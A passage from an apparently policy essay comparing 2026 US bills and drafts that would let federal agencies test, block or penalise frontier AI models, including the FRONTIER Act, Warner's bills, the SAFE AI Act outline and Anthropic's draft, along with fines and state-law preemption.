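Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5061 in July. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights, and details of how to run it, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A company that failed to do so would be fined at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available.

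For a launch on December 28, the deadline to deliver the weights would be December 7, the day the British report arrives. The NSA could try the British jailbreak on its own copy of the model the same day. But the summary describes a power to examine models and none to reject them, so a company that had met the deadline could launch on schedule whatever the NSA found.

The bill defines its target better than the FRONTIER Act does. It describes a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). This definition would cover a smaller but dangerous model. But a developer might not know whether its model qualified until it had tested it.

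Warner later proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have given the government access to models 45 days before release. Under the bill, the government would have had the model in the British report by November 13, in time to find the jailbreak itself. Opponents blocked the bill in the Senate on September 29, 2026.

### An outline, a leaked draft and stalled talks

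On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A court might read "immediate" more strictly than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending". If the court required an attack to be close, the British jailbreak would probably not meet the standard. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts and safety leaders for advice on the text.

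AI companies have also drafted proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

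The Anthropic draft and the FRONTIER Act use almost the same standard, but they give the first decision to different people. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could stop a launch and defend the order later. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could launch unless a judge had agreed to stop it. The government could probably get a hearing in time with three weeks' warning, but it might not if testers found the jailbreak the night before the company published the weights.

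Senate Majority Leader John Thune negotiated with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports, citing Reuters, that a draft would give developers a "duty of care" to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the government could block certain models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

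That last power might help the official as much as a power to block would. She could send the company the British result and ask what it had done about the weakness.

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models, while Cruz objected to giving an agency too much authority. Cruz had also said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. A bill limited to those threats would not cover a jailbreak that helped attack a hospital's computers.

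In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) still considered the talks the most likely route to a law that year. The talks had stalled by September 29, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bill before the election.

The table applies the four questions to each proposal whose terms are public or reported.

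| Proposal | Could an agency act on the British finding? | Before release? | What it must show | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | It could investigate but not order a shutdown | Rarely | A covered incident, outside testing | Up to $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if the model is above the computing threshold | Yes | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough at first | Up to $10 million a day; prison for willful violations |
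| Secure A.I. Development Act | The NSA could repeat the test | Access only, 21 days before | Nothing, because access is automatic | At least $100,000 a day |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Possibly | Unclear | Serious and immediate danger | Civil penalties, amount unannounced |
| Senate talks | Undecided | Yes | Undecided | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes, by going to court | Yes | Imminent catastrophic risk, to a judge's satisfaction | Not reported |

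### What defiance would cost

Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The Kill Switch Act's maximum fine for ignoring an order, $20 million a day, would be about 11 percent of that daily revenue. The FRONTIER Act's maximum would be a little over 5 percent. Warner's minimum of $100,000 equals about 47 seconds of revenue.

If Anthropic had defied a Kill Switch order for 18 days, the length of time Fable was offline, it would have owed at most $360 million. A company might pay that to keep its best model on sale, especially if it expected to win in court. The department would also have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before fining it.

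The FRONTIER Act has a lower fine but would be harder to defy. Anyone who willfully violated an order, or directed others to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. If the attorney general showed that a company was about to violate an order, a federal court would have to issue an injunction, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. A company that ignored the injunction would be in contempt of court. Executives are likely to worry more about prison and contempt than about their company losing 5 percent of its revenue.

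### Whether the government should have the power

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. Third Way, a center-left think tank, and several AI safety groups also want a statutory power with due process. The best argument for such a law is the June order, which showed that the government will take a model offline without one. Unless a law is passed, developers remain subject to orders that give few reasons and that courts can barely review.

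A clear power to block a model could also make the developers' voluntary promises more reliable. Under the accord they signed in September, a company's directors decide how to respond to an auditor's warning. The directors might be more willing to delay a launch if they knew the commerce secretary could delay it anyway.

The Cato Institute and other critics worry that officials would misuse the power for political ends, and the FRONTIER Act gives them some reason to. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary for AI security but wouldn't need her agreement, and could choose the officer who would hear the company's objections. An administration that disliked a developer could keep the developer's new model off the market for up to 45 days without having to convince a judge.

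Congress could reduce that danger by letting a court review a provisional order within a week. The order could stay in force in the meantime, so the public would lose little protection. Cruz's complaint about agency power would also be much weaker, because a secretary with a weak case would soon have to defend it in court.

Critics also fear delay. This is a fair objection to Warner's 45 days, which is half of the 90-day lead that some people think American models have over Chinese ones. A company could use the time for its own testing, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6, so the added delay might be shorter. The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because a developer wouldn't have to wait unless the secretary issued an order.

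ARI, a safety advocacy group, credits the bill with creating a way to halt deployment but objects that developers would still make the first decision. The bill would treat a model as adequately safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and ARI doubts that a company with a strong incentive to release a model would weigh them fairly. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organizations to check their work. If one of these organizations found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. UK AISI could also send a warning, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to consider it.

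### State laws as the price of a federal one

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

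The word "new" may cause trouble, because California could argue that SB 53's obligations, in force since January 2026, aren't new. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but judges usually give more weight to the text.

The bill could also leave a gap, because states would have to stop enforcing these rules as soon as it became law, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework. During that year, California might be unable to challenge the launch in the British case over a broken safety promise, and no federal promise would have replaced it.

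After that, the federal version would be stronger in some ways. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the US attorney general, or any state attorney general who joined the scheme, could ask a court to make a company follow its own framework. If a framework ruled out launching with a known jailbreak, a judge could enforce that rule.

The sponsors have already narrowed the clause. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that their June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". The July bill's restriction covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower clause in a statement published by Capitol Releases, while ARI objects that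 it would restrict states permanently.

State officials and many Democrats oppose preemption. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise a federal "floor – not a ceiling", which would let states go further. Both the Senate draft and Anthropic's included some preemption, though Anthropic said its wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

### What happens in January

The House hasn't passed either bill with a shutdown power. The FRONTIER Act has been pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee since July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On September 16, Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced a joint appeal to House leaders (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders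 to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

Any of these bills that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the new Congress, so Thune and Cruz will no longer control the agendas of the Senate and its Commerce Committee. The committee's top Democrat, who would normally become its chair, has her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

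The change probably helps proposals that leave state laws alone, such as the SAFE AI Act. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and President Trump could veto a bill that passes, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. His administration has wanted a federal law partly because it could displace state laws, so displacing them is the concession most likely to get his signature and also the most likely to lose Democratic votes.
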